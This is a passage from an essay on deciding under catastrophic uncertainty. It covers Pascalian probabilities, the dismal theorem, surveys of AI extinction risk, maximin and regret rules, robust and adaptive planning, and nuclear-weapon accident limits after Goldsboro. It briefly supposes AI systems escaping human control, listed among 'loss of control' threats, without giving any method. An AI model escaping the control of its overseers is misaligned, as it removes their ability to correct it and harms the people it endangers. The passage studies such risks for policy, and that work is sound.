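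Beckstead and Thomas suggest repairing the rule by ordering outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends, provided the total probability of each end is below the threshold, rather than ignoring individual outcomes. This handles the ten million tickets correctly. But once a disaster falls inside the ignored end, making it a thousand times worse doesn't affect the decision unless the options are otherwise tied.

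A threshold is more useful for deciding what to investigate, because nobody has time to study every story with a one in a trillion chance of being true. But a regulator who decides not to study a risk hasn't shown that it is harmless, and should look again if similar risks accumulate. Lundgren and Stefánsson likewise distinguish ignoring a risk from accepting it. A patient may accept a large risk of side effects after weighing it against the medicine's benefits.

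### The dismal theorem

Climate economists encountered a related problem. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that when nobody knows a limit to how bad things could get, cost-benefit analysis under certain conditions puts an infinite value on protecting future income. He named this result the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it implies that society should give up almost everything now to be a little safer later.

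The theorem depends on whether the probability of disasters falls faster than their severity rises. Suppose each disaster in a series is ten times as bad as the one before but a fifth as likely. Each then adds twice as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total has no limit. If each is instead a twentieth as likely, it adds half as much as the one before, and the total stays finite. Statisticians say a distribution has a "fat tail" when the probability of extreme outcomes falls off slowly.

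Weitzman gives a reason to expect fat tails. A bell curve has thin tails, but only for someone who knows how wide the curve is. Millions of measurements have established the width for human heights, but climate scientists have to estimate the range of possible warming from limited evidence. Weitzman proved that, in his model, uncertainty about the width makes extreme outcomes much more likely than a bell curve would suggest, and that no finite amount of data removes the effect. As an illustration, he used a 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C of warming over about two centuries and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C, though he called these "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

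The key assumption in Weitzman's model is that a lost dollar hurts more the poorer people already are, and that the hurt grows without limit as income approaches zero. Combined with a fat tail, this makes the worst and least likely outcomes outweigh all the others.

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) argues against treating zero income as infinitely bad. Under that assumption, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact is one in 10<sup>1,000,000</sup>, which no real society would do. Nordhaus would treat near-zero income as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, much as health economists put a finite value on preventing a death. He also shows that even with a fat tail, the expected loss stays finite unless the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk. When he looked at historical collapses in consumption,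 the tail did not seem fat enough to make the expected loss infinite.

The economist Robert Pindyck made a similar reply in 2011. He argued that it makes little sense for the value of an extra dollar to rise without limit, and that setting a limit removes the infinite result. Depending on the limit, a thin-tailed distribution can even justify more spending than a fat-tailed one, because it may put more probability on bad but not extreme outcomes.

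Weitzman had expected this kind of reply, and his 2009 paper sets a floor under income, based on how much society would pay to avoid the end of civilisation. If that value is 100 times annual income per person, the floor is about 1 per cent of today's income; if it is 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1 per cent. The floor removes the infinity, but the recommendation then depends heavily on a number that nobody knows. In a later exchange, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to these basic ideas than to the theorem.

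Nordhaus and Pindyck make the stronger argument about infinity, but Weitzman is right that a finite answer can still depend on the tail. Nordhaus offers a practical way to check whether it does. For example, a planner deciding how close to a fault line people may build could start with a once-in-100-years earthquake and get a distance of 100 metres, then repeat the calculation for rarer and larger earthquakes. If the distance levels off, the planner can use it. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, the calculation has no best answer and the planner needs another way to choose.

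Nordhaus also points out that the theorem does not take policies into account. If no one could deflect the very largest asteroids, they should not affect spending on deflection. In the break-even rule, *r* is then zero, so the precaution is not worthwhile however large *L* is.

### Risks of 1 or 10 per cent

The puzzles about tiny probabilities do not apply to a danger with a probability of 1 per cent or more, though people sometimes dismiss such dangers as Pascal's muggings. Fermi's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of a chain reaction described an ordinary risk, and a 1 per cent chance of a fatal accident is one too.

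"Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian" (Lewis, 2023) puts the boundary for Pascalian probabilities no higher than about one in a million, because people routinely act on risks between that and one in a thousand. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flying hours, and fewer than one flight in a million has an engine failure that leads to a fatal crash. Pilots still train for engine failure and plan for it before every take-off, and passengers regard this as good practice. Astronomers search for asteroids that could destroy civilisation, although Lewis puts the chance of such an impact between one in a million and one in ten million a century.

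Perhaps some of these precautions are excessive. Lewis accepts that slightly laxer airline safety might save enough money to justify an extra crash. But someone would have to show this by comparing costs and benefits, not by saying that one in a million is too small to think about.

A small contribution to reducing a risk is also different from a small risk. One voter in a large election may have less than a one in a million chance of deciding the result, and one safety researcher may lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by less than that. If a thousand researchers together lower a 10 per cent risk to 9 per cent, each lowers it by one in 100,000 on average. A funder can judge the whole programme by the usual rule. Anyone who rejected each researcher separately for making too little difference would repeat the mistake the regulators made with the thousand ventures.

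Many estimates of AI risk are well above any threshold philosophers propose. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. These figures may be far too high, but if so, the right response is to argue for a lower number. Someone who thinks the risk is one in 1,000 should give it a tenth of the weight it would deserve at one in 100, which can still be a great deal.

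### What reducing AI risk is worth

Economists have begun to apply this kind of calculation to AI. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) counts only people alive today and starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans in effect gave up about 4 per cent of GDP, a country's annual output, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. US government agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000.

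Money can't necessarily buy complete safety, so Jones builds a model with these baseline assumptions:

- Without any spending, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and the danger arrives in ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent.

In the March 2025 draft, Jones concludes that the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including risks from zero to 2 per cent. The best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. In the published chapter, Jones likewise concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

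The draft's percentages are too high for its own assumptions. Removing all of the removable risk, half a percentage point, is worth 0.005 × $10 million = $50,000 per person, but spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. The draft seems to mix units. It treats ten years of income as one unit when counting the cost of spending, but values a life at 180 times one year's consumption. This overvalues lives tenfold relative to money. In Jones's test, the result must be above 1 for any spending to be worthwhile. The baseline scores 3, but with consistent units it scores 0.3, so the best amount would be zero.

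The answer that we should spend nothing is also hard to believe. It assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove only a quarter of the risk, so even the first dollar does very little good. Some real programmes may be cheap and effective. In a country of 300 million people, a programme that lowered the risk from 1 per cent to 0.999 per cent would save 3,000 lives in expectation, worth $30 billion. There is therefore a strong case for spending billions on measures that plausibly work, even at a 1 per cent risk. Spending a sixth of national income would require a much higher risk, much more effective measures, or a large weight on future generations.

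Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, estimate how much society would pay to be certain of avoiding an AI disaster. They assume that AI could raise economic growth to 30 per cent a year. Even when they set the risk parameters at 1 per cent, to match the low estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, they find that society would give up at least 10 per cent of its consumption every year, forever, for that certainty. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But their figure is for a measure that removes the risk completely, and no such measure is available. To show that society spends too little, they would also need evidence of how much additional spending would reduce the risk.

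However, Jones reports the surprising result, from an earlier paper, that people might rationally accept quite large risks from AI if it also made them live longer. Extra income is poor compensation for a risk of death because each additional dollar matters less to someone who is already rich, whereas extra years of life don't lose their value so quickly. Suppose AI would double a person's remaining life from 40 years to 80, but with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone immediately. Expected remaining life would rise from 40 years to 0.8 × 80 = 64.

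The choice usually includes building AI later. If waiting ten years would cut the risk to 2 per cent, the same person could expect to live about 69 more years (10 + 0.98 × 60), and should prefer to wait. Someone with only five years left would not live to see the safer system, and would do better by this measure to accept the 20 per cent risk now.

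## Choosing when probabilities are not agreed

A government can use the break-even rule only if it can say roughly how likely the catastrophe is. For AI, its advisers may give estimates that differ by a factor of thousands, some above the break-even threshold and some below it. The government can then look for a policy that makes sense on most of these estimates, or use a decision rule that needs no probabilities.

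### How far apart the estimates are

Estimates of AI risk differ in their time limits, their assumptions and what they mean by "doom". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three estimates from AI researchers, but these differences make it impossible to tell from the figures how far the three disagree. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 per cent but gave no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years, assuming that governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown.

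A good survey specifies its question and assumptions. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to estimate the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 10 per cent if it progresses fast enough to match or surpass the best humans.

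Medians don't show how much individuals disagree. In 2022 the same institute ran a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, spent months trying to change each other's minds about threats to humanity. According to a reader's comment on the forum post *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, their estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37 per cent, even excluding the highest and lowest 5 per cent of answers.

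Experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. For a nuclear catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, the median was 8 per cent among experts and 4 per cent among superforecasters. For an AI catastrophe of that size, the medians were 12 and 2 per cent. But people have disagreed widely about nuclear war too, even when they had the same intelligence reports. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put it at no more than one in 100.

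Language models' estimates vary much less than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models to a question that AI researchers had answered in 2023. The median was 10 per cent, and nine in ten answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The researchers' median was 5 per cent and their mean 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Developers train their models on much of the same text, so the 241 answers are closer to one estimate than to 241 independent ones.

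### Should governments use such numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. One is to count similar events, as car insurers do, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened before. Another is to use a trusted model. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit from the thousands of small impacts they have seen, but nobody has such a model of technical progress and politics. That leaves personal judgement, which others might trust if the forecaster has often been right.

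Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a good record on ordinary events is almost no evidence of skill at forecasting very rare ones. They imagine two forecasters. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1 per cent, so she reports a one-in-a-million risk as 1 per cent, ten thousand times too high. If events of every probability are equally common, their forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred, and their scores hardly differ even there. Showing reliably which forecaster is better would take on the order of 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring method and about a trillion under another.

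They also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Some scoring methods give an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher estimate.

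Their remaining argument is political. A government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and others do not have to accept one person's hunch as an explanation.

Critics answer that a government can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. If it rejects the $1 billion measure from the break-even example as not worth the money, it is treating the risk as below 1 in 5,000. If its officials call the risk "negligible", nobody can tell whether they mean one in a thousand or one in a billion, so nobody can challenge them. Axios reports that Yann LeCun considers any figure for the risk a wild guess, but also says that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which is itself a judgement of probability.

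Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgement themselves when they write that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase" the risk of extinction. A reader commenting under their essay asks how they can know this if estimates of that risk are so unreliable.

Numbers also make it easier to notice when opinion changes. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine was 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 and 45 per cent in late January. It reached 70 per cent on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. Someone who read only the commentators would have struggled to see a trend.

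Another comment under the essay points out that most estimates of AI risk already include a guess about what governments and companies will do. Suppose a forecaster says 2 per cent because she expects strict regulation. If a government then cites her 2 per cent as a reason not to regulate, her estimate no longer applies. Better forecasters couldn't fix this problem, but forecasts that state their assumptions, like those for slow and rapid progress, partly avoid it.

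Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case against setting a budget by multiplying a survey's median probability estimate by eight billion lives. Their case against asking advisers for numbers is much weaker, because the numbers let a government see where its advisers disagree and by how much. They themselves recommend policies "compatible with a range of possible estimates", and a government can't check whether a policy meets that standard unless somebody states the range.

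### Maximin and minimax regret

Suppose a government has to decide about a technology that could cause a catastrophe if one feasibility barrier gives way. The barrier may hold, weaken slowly enough for people to notice, or fail suddenly. The government can let the developers proceed, make them work in stages with checks in between, or stop them. The payoffs below are illustrative. Positive numbers are benefits, negative numbers are losses, and stopping counts as zero.

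| Policy | Barrier holds | Barrier weakens with warning | Barrier fails suddenly | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −400 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Staged development | 80 | 40 | −700 | −700 | 700 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

*Maximin* means choosing the policy whose worst payoff is the least bad. The worst payoffs are −1,000, −700 and 0, so a government that follows this rule will stop.

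Under maximin, only the worst case matters. The government would still stop even if proceeding were worth a million whenever the barrier held. In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi gave the example of a New Yorker who can take a dull, badly paid job at home or a much better one in Chicago. She would have to fly there, and the plane might crash. Under maximin she must stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is.

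*Minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, takes account of missed benefits. A policy's regret in each future is the best payoff possible in that future (100, 40 and 0 here) minus the payoff the policy delivers. For staged development the regrets are 20, 0 and 700. The government picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which is again to stop.

The two rules give different answers when the benefits are larger. Suppose that, if the barrier holds, the technology would be worth 900, or 880 under staged development. Stopping would then have a regret of 900, and staged development would have the smallest maximum regret. Stopping would still be the best option under maximin.

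Rennels and colleagues show how much the choice of rule can matter. Under the climate policy with the smallest maximum regret across their 100 models, the world stops adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere in 2050. When they instead gave every model the same probability and maximised the expected result, that date was nearly thirty years later. Peak warming under the minimax-regret policy averaged 2.2°C and did not exceed 2.6°C in any model, whereas some other policies led to 5°C.

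An odd flaw of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the answer. For example, the original table could include a crash programme that is worth 900 if the barrier holds but loses 2,000 if it weakens and 3,000 if it fails suddenly. The government would never pick this programme, but it raises the best payoff when the barrier holds to 900. The largest regret is then 900 for stopping and 820 for staged development, so the rule now favours staged development.

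### What a little probability adds

The advisers may agree on one probability even if they can't agree on all of them. Suppose they accept a 20 per cent chance that the barrier weakens with warning, but dispute the chance *s* that it fails suddenly. The barrier then holds with probability 0.8 − *s*, and the expected payoff of staged development is

80 × (0.8 − *s*) + 40 × 0.2 − 700 × *s* = 72 − 780*s*

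This is above zero, the payoff of stopping, as long as *s* is below about 9 per cent. The same calculation for proceeding gives −1,100*s*, which is never above zero. So an adviser who puts the probability of sudden failure at one in a million and another who puts it at 5 per cent can both recommend staged development, though their estimates differ by a factor of 50,000. An adviser who puts it at 15 per cent will recommend stopping.

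Neither maximin nor minimax regret can use that agreement, because both depend on which futures are in the table. If the government leaves out sudden failure because nobody has described how it would happen, both rules favour staged development. They also favour it if the government keeps sudden failure but adds a fourth future, in which a natural pandemic strikes that the technology would have prevented. Suppose stopping now has a payoff of −800 in that future, while the other policies have the same payoffs as when the barrier holds. Stopping now then has a worst payoff of −800 and a largest regret of 900, compared with −700 and 700 for staged development. People who can't agree on probabilities may therefore end up disagreeing about which futures to list instead.

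### When precaution makes sense

The precautionary principle is an older answer to the same problem. In the mild version that governments adopted at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions forbid any activity that might do serious harm until someone has shown that it is safe.

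The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything, including precaution. Banning a drug may kill the patients it would have cured. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany sped up the closure of its nuclear reactors. Economists later estimated that air pollution from the mostly coal-fired power stations that replaced them was killing about 1,100 people a year. A strong version of the principle would have forbidden both keeping the reactors and closing them.

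The philosopher Stephen Gardiner had an answer in 2006. He treats the principle as maximin, but only under conditions that he adapts from John Rawls:

- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that they cannot accept.
- The outcomes under consideration are all realistic.

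Under these conditions the New Yorker can fly to Chicago, because she knows crashes are very rare and she cares a lot about the better job. The paralysis Sunstein describes also becomes much less common. If stopping could cost 800, it no longer guarantees an acceptable minimum, so Gardiner's principle doesn't apply. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle against catastrophes, provided governments also count the costs and dangers of the precautions.

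For AI, people disagree most about the second condition. Vermeer argues that people care too much about AI's benefits to stop, which amounts to denying the condition. Someone who thinks a halt would only delay those benefits could say that the condition nearly holds.

### Which possibilities belong on the list

To apply Gardiner's last condition, we need a way to tell realistic outcomes from fantasies. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has studied arguments that appeal to a mere possibility, such as "this might destroy us, and you can't prove that it won't". He suggests two tests that anyone can apply without knowing a probability.

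The first test, as with the dropped pencil, is to look for an opposite effect that is just as plausible. In Hansson's example, the worry about releasing a new species of earthworm passes this test, because more could go wrong if people release it than if they don't.

The second test is to look for another cause. If the feared effect could happen just as easily without the action, it is no argument against the action. Trials of AI uplift in biology in effect run this test as an experiment, since they include a group without AI.

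Some possibilities pass both tests without becoming much more definite. Hansson would take them more seriously if the action is truly new, if nothing limits how far its effects could spread or how long they could last, or if it disturbs a complex system such as an ecosystem. The cosmic-ray argument answered the concern about novelty, because similar collisions had already occurred in nature. AI systems that match the best human researchers have no such precedent. If people can download a model, there are also few limits on how far its effects could spread or how long they could last.

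These tests work best for ruling out bad arguments. A possibility that passes them deserves a column in the table, but people can still disagree about whether an opposite effect is equally plausible. If one person says that AI might cause a pandemic, another can reply that AI might also prevent one. To make progress, both have to describe how the outcome they propose would happen and look for evidence.

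### Robust decision making

In robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed in the early 2000s, planners start with a policy and search for the futures in which it fails. Planners usually work in the other direction, predicting the future and then choosing the best policy for it.

1. The people with a stake in the decision agree on their aims, the policies open to them, the things they don't know, and a computer model that connects these.
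2. The computer runs each policy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. Nobody has to say how likely each combination is.
3. Analysts look for a simple description of the combinations in which a policy does badly.
4. They adjust the policy to cope with those, or design a new one, and run the model again. At the end they show the decision-makers what each policy gains and gives up.

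The illustrative table can be used for a small version of this analysis. Suppose the advisers can't agree on the total chance that the barrier fails, or on the share of failures that would come with a warning. Varying the chance of failure from 5 to 50 per cent in steps of five percentage points, and the share with a warning from zero to 100 per cent in steps of ten, gives 110 combinations. Staged development has a lower expected payoff than stopping in 58 of them.

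In 42 of those 58 combinations, the barrier has at least a 20 per cent chance of failing and no more than half of failures come with a warning. Staged development does worse than stopping in every combination that meets both conditions. The advisers can now leave aside the exact probabilities and ask whether both conditions could plausibly hold, and whether better monitoring would raise the share of failures that come with a warning.

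A water agency in southern California used the full method to test its long-term plan. The plan did badly when rainfall dropped sharply, climate change cut the supply of imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could watch for those conditions and prepare for them without first agreeing on how likely they were.

The main criticism is that choosing the ranges still requires judgements about probability. The figure of 58 out of 110 is not a probability, and it would change with different steps. An analyst who had considered failure chances only up to 10 per cent would have found no combination in which staged development did worse than stopping. The method also needs a model that the parties trust at least as a rough guide. Water planners have one because they know how rain fills reservoirs, but nobody has a comparable model of how an AI system might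 escape human control.

### Info-gap analysis

The Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap analysis for people who have a best estimate but no idea how wrong it is. They first decide what result they need. Then they ask how far the truth could be from their estimate before the policy stops delivering it. In symbols, if *u* is the uncertain quantity, *ũ* the best estimate of it and *r* the result they need, then

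robustness of a policy = the largest *h* for which its payoff is at least *r* whenever *u* is within *h* of *ũ*

In the case with a 20 per cent chance of weakening with warning, suppose the best estimate of sudden failure is 2 per cent. If the government only requires staged development to do no worse than stopping, the true chance can be as high as 9.2 per cent, so the robustness is 7.2 percentage points. If it requires an expected payoff of at least 40, the true chance can't exceed 4.1 per cent, and the robustness falls to 2.1 points. The government can therefore see how much margin for error it gives up by requiring a higher payoff. Stopping can't deliver 40, however accurate the estimate is.

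The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticised the method for years, pointing out that it is a form of maximin applied only to the neighbourhood of the best estimate. If the uncertainty is severe, the truth may lie far outside that neighbourhood. In the example, staged development has no robustness for an adviser whose best estimate is 15 per cent, because at that probability it already does worse than stopping. The government would still have to choose between advisers. The method is therefore better suited to questions where people agree on a starting estimate and worry only about its accuracy.

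A group that included Lempert compared the two methods in 2012 on the same climate problem, in which warming might cross an unknown threshold. The methods led to similar but not identical recommendations.

### Adaptive plans and signposts

Many decisions don't have to be final. An adaptive plan sets out what to do now and what to do later if things change. Planners work out what conditions would make each measure inadequate. They then choose first steps that keep later options open, and name signposts, which are observable events that trigger a change of policy.

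London's flood defences follow a plan of this kind. The planners listed measures for different amounts of sea-level rise, rather than relying on one forecast for 2100. The measures range from higher walls to a new barrier across the Thames, and the planners worked out how long each would take to build. The Environment Agency monitors the river and reviews the plan regularly. Its 2023 update brought forward the date for raising central London's defences by 15 years, to 2050.

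Sea level makes a good signpost because it rises slowly and anybody can measure it. With AI, a signpost may leave very little time to act, and one that comes too late is useless. On the AI Security Institute's hardened network, one model had no successes and the next succeeded in every completed run, so anyone waiting for occasional successes would have had no warning.

In the illustrative table, much of the value of staged development depends on warning. Suppose the barrier has a 25 per cent chance of failing, with or without warning. Staged development then beats stopping only if at least 62 per cent of failures come with a warning. The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters disagree about whether to expect such warnings. Some expected smaller disasters to push governments into protective measures before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, and others did not. The median expert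 gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, but such an event might not come before a larger one.

The payoff of 40 applies only if the government acts on the warning. Suppose that ignoring a warning gives the same payoff as proceeding, −400. With a 20 per cent chance of weakening with warning and a 5 per cent chance of sudden failure, staged development is better than stopping only if the government acts on at least five warnings in eight.

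Governments have several reasons to hesitate. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that false alarms damage trust in the signposts and create pressure to relax them, while missed signals let harm build up unnoticed. Monitoring also needs continued funding, or it becomes an occasional check. He also cites climate-game experiments, in which players contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. Cooperation collapses when players don't know the threshold for disaster, even if they all want to avoid it.

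The wording of a signpost matters too. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because the models were already on the market. That exclusion is acceptable in a forecasting question, but a safety plan with the same wording would not have been triggered.

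### Who has used these methods

Nuclear engineers have mostly relied on probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* traces their approach to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its analysts broke a reactor accident into smaller failures, such as a stuck valve or an operator's mistake, gave each a probability and combined them. The method works if engineers can list in advance how the parts may fail, which they can't yet do for a general-purpose AI system used in all kinds of settings. The paper still favours explicit quantitative models over descriptions in words, and it presents a version of the nuclear method that gives bands of risk instead of single figures.

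After Fukushima, American regulators added a requirement that depends much less on such calculations. Every nuclear plant must be able to keep its fuel cool with portable pumps and generators, whatever has disabled the fixed ones. This policy is robust in the ordinary sense that it helps after a flood, an earthquake or something nobody thought of, though the regulators did not arrive at it by simulating thousands of futures.

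Rennels and colleagues carried out a full minimax-regret analysis in 2026, testing every policy in every model, but they could build on decades of climate modelling. Work on AI has not got that far. Moon, LaTourrette and colleagues, including Lempert, assessed six threats for the US government, among them nuclear war and AI. They explain why they do not focus on probabilities, but they did not test policies across simulated futures. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience and better evidence in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, and have not tried to quantify the probabilities.

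Mengesha recommends robust decision making for AI but does not carry it out. He proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their plans for given emergencies. An outside body could then compare the plans and find the gaps before an emergency. AI companies already have their own triggers, but these mainly concern what each company will do by itself.

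The closest thing to an application is a pilot in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), which starts from the failure of Britain's pandemic plans. Influenza headed the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the preparations did not allow for a disease like Covid-19 that people spread before they feel ill. The register's underlying assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years.

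The team instead asked what a government would need to be able to do in many different AI emergencies. They considered four threats: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks, and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each, they looked for scenarios that covered every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm. They did this to avoid the imbalance of an earlier American list, in which 12 of 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism. They then rated each government capability on whether it would help in each scenario, whether anything could replace it, and what harm it might do.

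Mengesha and colleagues describe this as applying the principles of robust decision making. It is not the full method, because no model simulates what happens in each scenario and the ratings come from the research team's judgement. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and say they consider the rankings tentative.

One study ranked crisis-response capabilities under five decision rules, including one that counts only measures that help without backfiring and one that considers only the worst scenarios. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost every rule. The exception was the rule that counts only measures able to stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use met it in 32 per cent. If larger studies confirm these rankings,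 a government could begin by mobilising institutions and working with other countries before there is agreement on probabilities or a decision rule.

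## Setting risk limits and the burden of proof

An engineer or a company's release team can't act on "we couldn't rule it out" unless somebody has decided how much risk is acceptable, who has to show that the risk is below that level, and what happens if nobody can show whether it is. The US nuclear weapons programme set numerical limits on acceptable risk in 1968, while AI companies and governments have so far argued mostly about the burden of proof.

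### From impossible to improbable

Crews of the early American bombers kept the nuclear core apart from the rest of the bomb until shortly before use, so a crash or fire before then could not cause a nuclear explosion. *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a history by Weaver, an engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory, counts more than 30 accidents and incidents between 1951 and 1960.

In the late 1950s the designers changed to sealed weapons, with the core already inside. These were quicker to use and could also go on missiles, but an accidental nuclear explosion was now improbable rather than physically impossible, because only switches and sensors prevented it. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) quotes the reassurances of the time. The military chiefs called the risk negligible, citing "four separate control mechanisms", and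 a briefing officer told President Eisenhower in 1958 that the probability "approaches zero".

### Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each fell out. In *The final switch*, Wellerstein (2013) uses Sandia's documents to reconstruct what happened to one of them.

1. A pin kept the bomb's generator switched off. The crew could pull the pin from the cockpit with a cord, but the aircraft twisted so violently as it broke up that it pulled the pin out by itself.
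2. As the bomb fell out of the aircraft, a cable came loose and the generator started to power the bomb.
3. Pressure switches detected the fall, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on.
4. The bomb hit the ground, and a crush switch sent the signal to fire.

One switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe" and stopped the signal. The Sandia engineer Parker Jones concluded in 1969 that the bomb had four safety mechanisms and that the accident had defeated three.

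Several of those mechanisms worked by checking that the bomb had left an aircraft and was falling, which also happens when the aircraft breaks up. They had seemed separate because each guarded a different step. If four safeguards each had a one in 100 chance of failing, and failed independently, the chance of an explosion would be one in 100 million. If a single event defeated three of them, the chance would be one in 100.

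The last switch was not very dependable either. Sandia's engineers knew of some 30 incidents in which this kind of switch had operated by accident. On the second Goldsboro bomb, the impact turned the switch to "armed", according to the National Security Archive. There was no nuclear explosion because the impact also damaged the switch's contacts, and because the bomb's parachute had not opened, so the timer never started the high-voltage battery. Accounts conflict on whether the bomb's conventional explosive went off.

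Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in 1963 that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented a nuclear explosion. A defender of the design could reply that it had four safeguards so that one would remain if three failed, and that one did remain. Nobody can work out from 30 incidents how likely the switch was to fail that day without knowing how many flights passed without an incident. But the accident disproved the assumption that the four safeguards would fail separately.

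### The limits of 1968

The first attempts to set a limit on the risk of accidental nuclear explosions compared it with the risk from natural disasters. Hellman's *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report* explains that one attempt assumed accidental explosions could acceptably kill about as many Americans a year, on average, as hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes. Hellman does not necessarily share that assumption. According to Weaver, an early study of this kind set the limits at a chance of one in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 a year for atomic bombs. At the atomic bomb limit, the chance of an accidental explosion within ten years is almost 8 per cent.

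By the late 1960s, officials were quoting probabilities of an explosion without saying whether they covered one weapon or the whole arsenal, or one year or a weapon's lifetime. The United States had about 30,000 nuclear weapons, so a chance of "one in a million a year" for each weapon meant about a 3 per cent chance a year of an explosion somewhere in the arsenal. That was 30,000 times higher than if the figure covered the whole arsenal.

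In March 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy matters, settled the units. Before a weapon receives the signal that prepares it for arming, the probability that a malfunction causes a nuclear explosion must not exceed

- one in a billion over the lifetime of each weapon, in normal storage and handling
- one in a million each time a weapon is in an accident or another abnormal situation, such as a fire.

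Wolfgang (2012) writes in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* that any nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT counts as an explosion.

The National Security Archive describes the standard differently, as one in a million a year for an arsenal of at least 10,000 weapons. The two versions can be reconciled. If each of 10,000 weapons has a one in a billion chance of exploding over a ten-year life, the yearly chance for the whole arsenal is about one in a million. If one weapon a year is in an accident, that adds another one in a million.

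Walske's limits cover only malfunctions, not a deliberate war or an attack that a president orders because of a false alarm. Every American weapon could therefore meet the limits while the risk of nuclear catastrophe remained high. The limits also don't restrict how many accidents happen. The air force had reduced that number separately in January 1968, when it stopped keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock the day after a B-52 with four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland.

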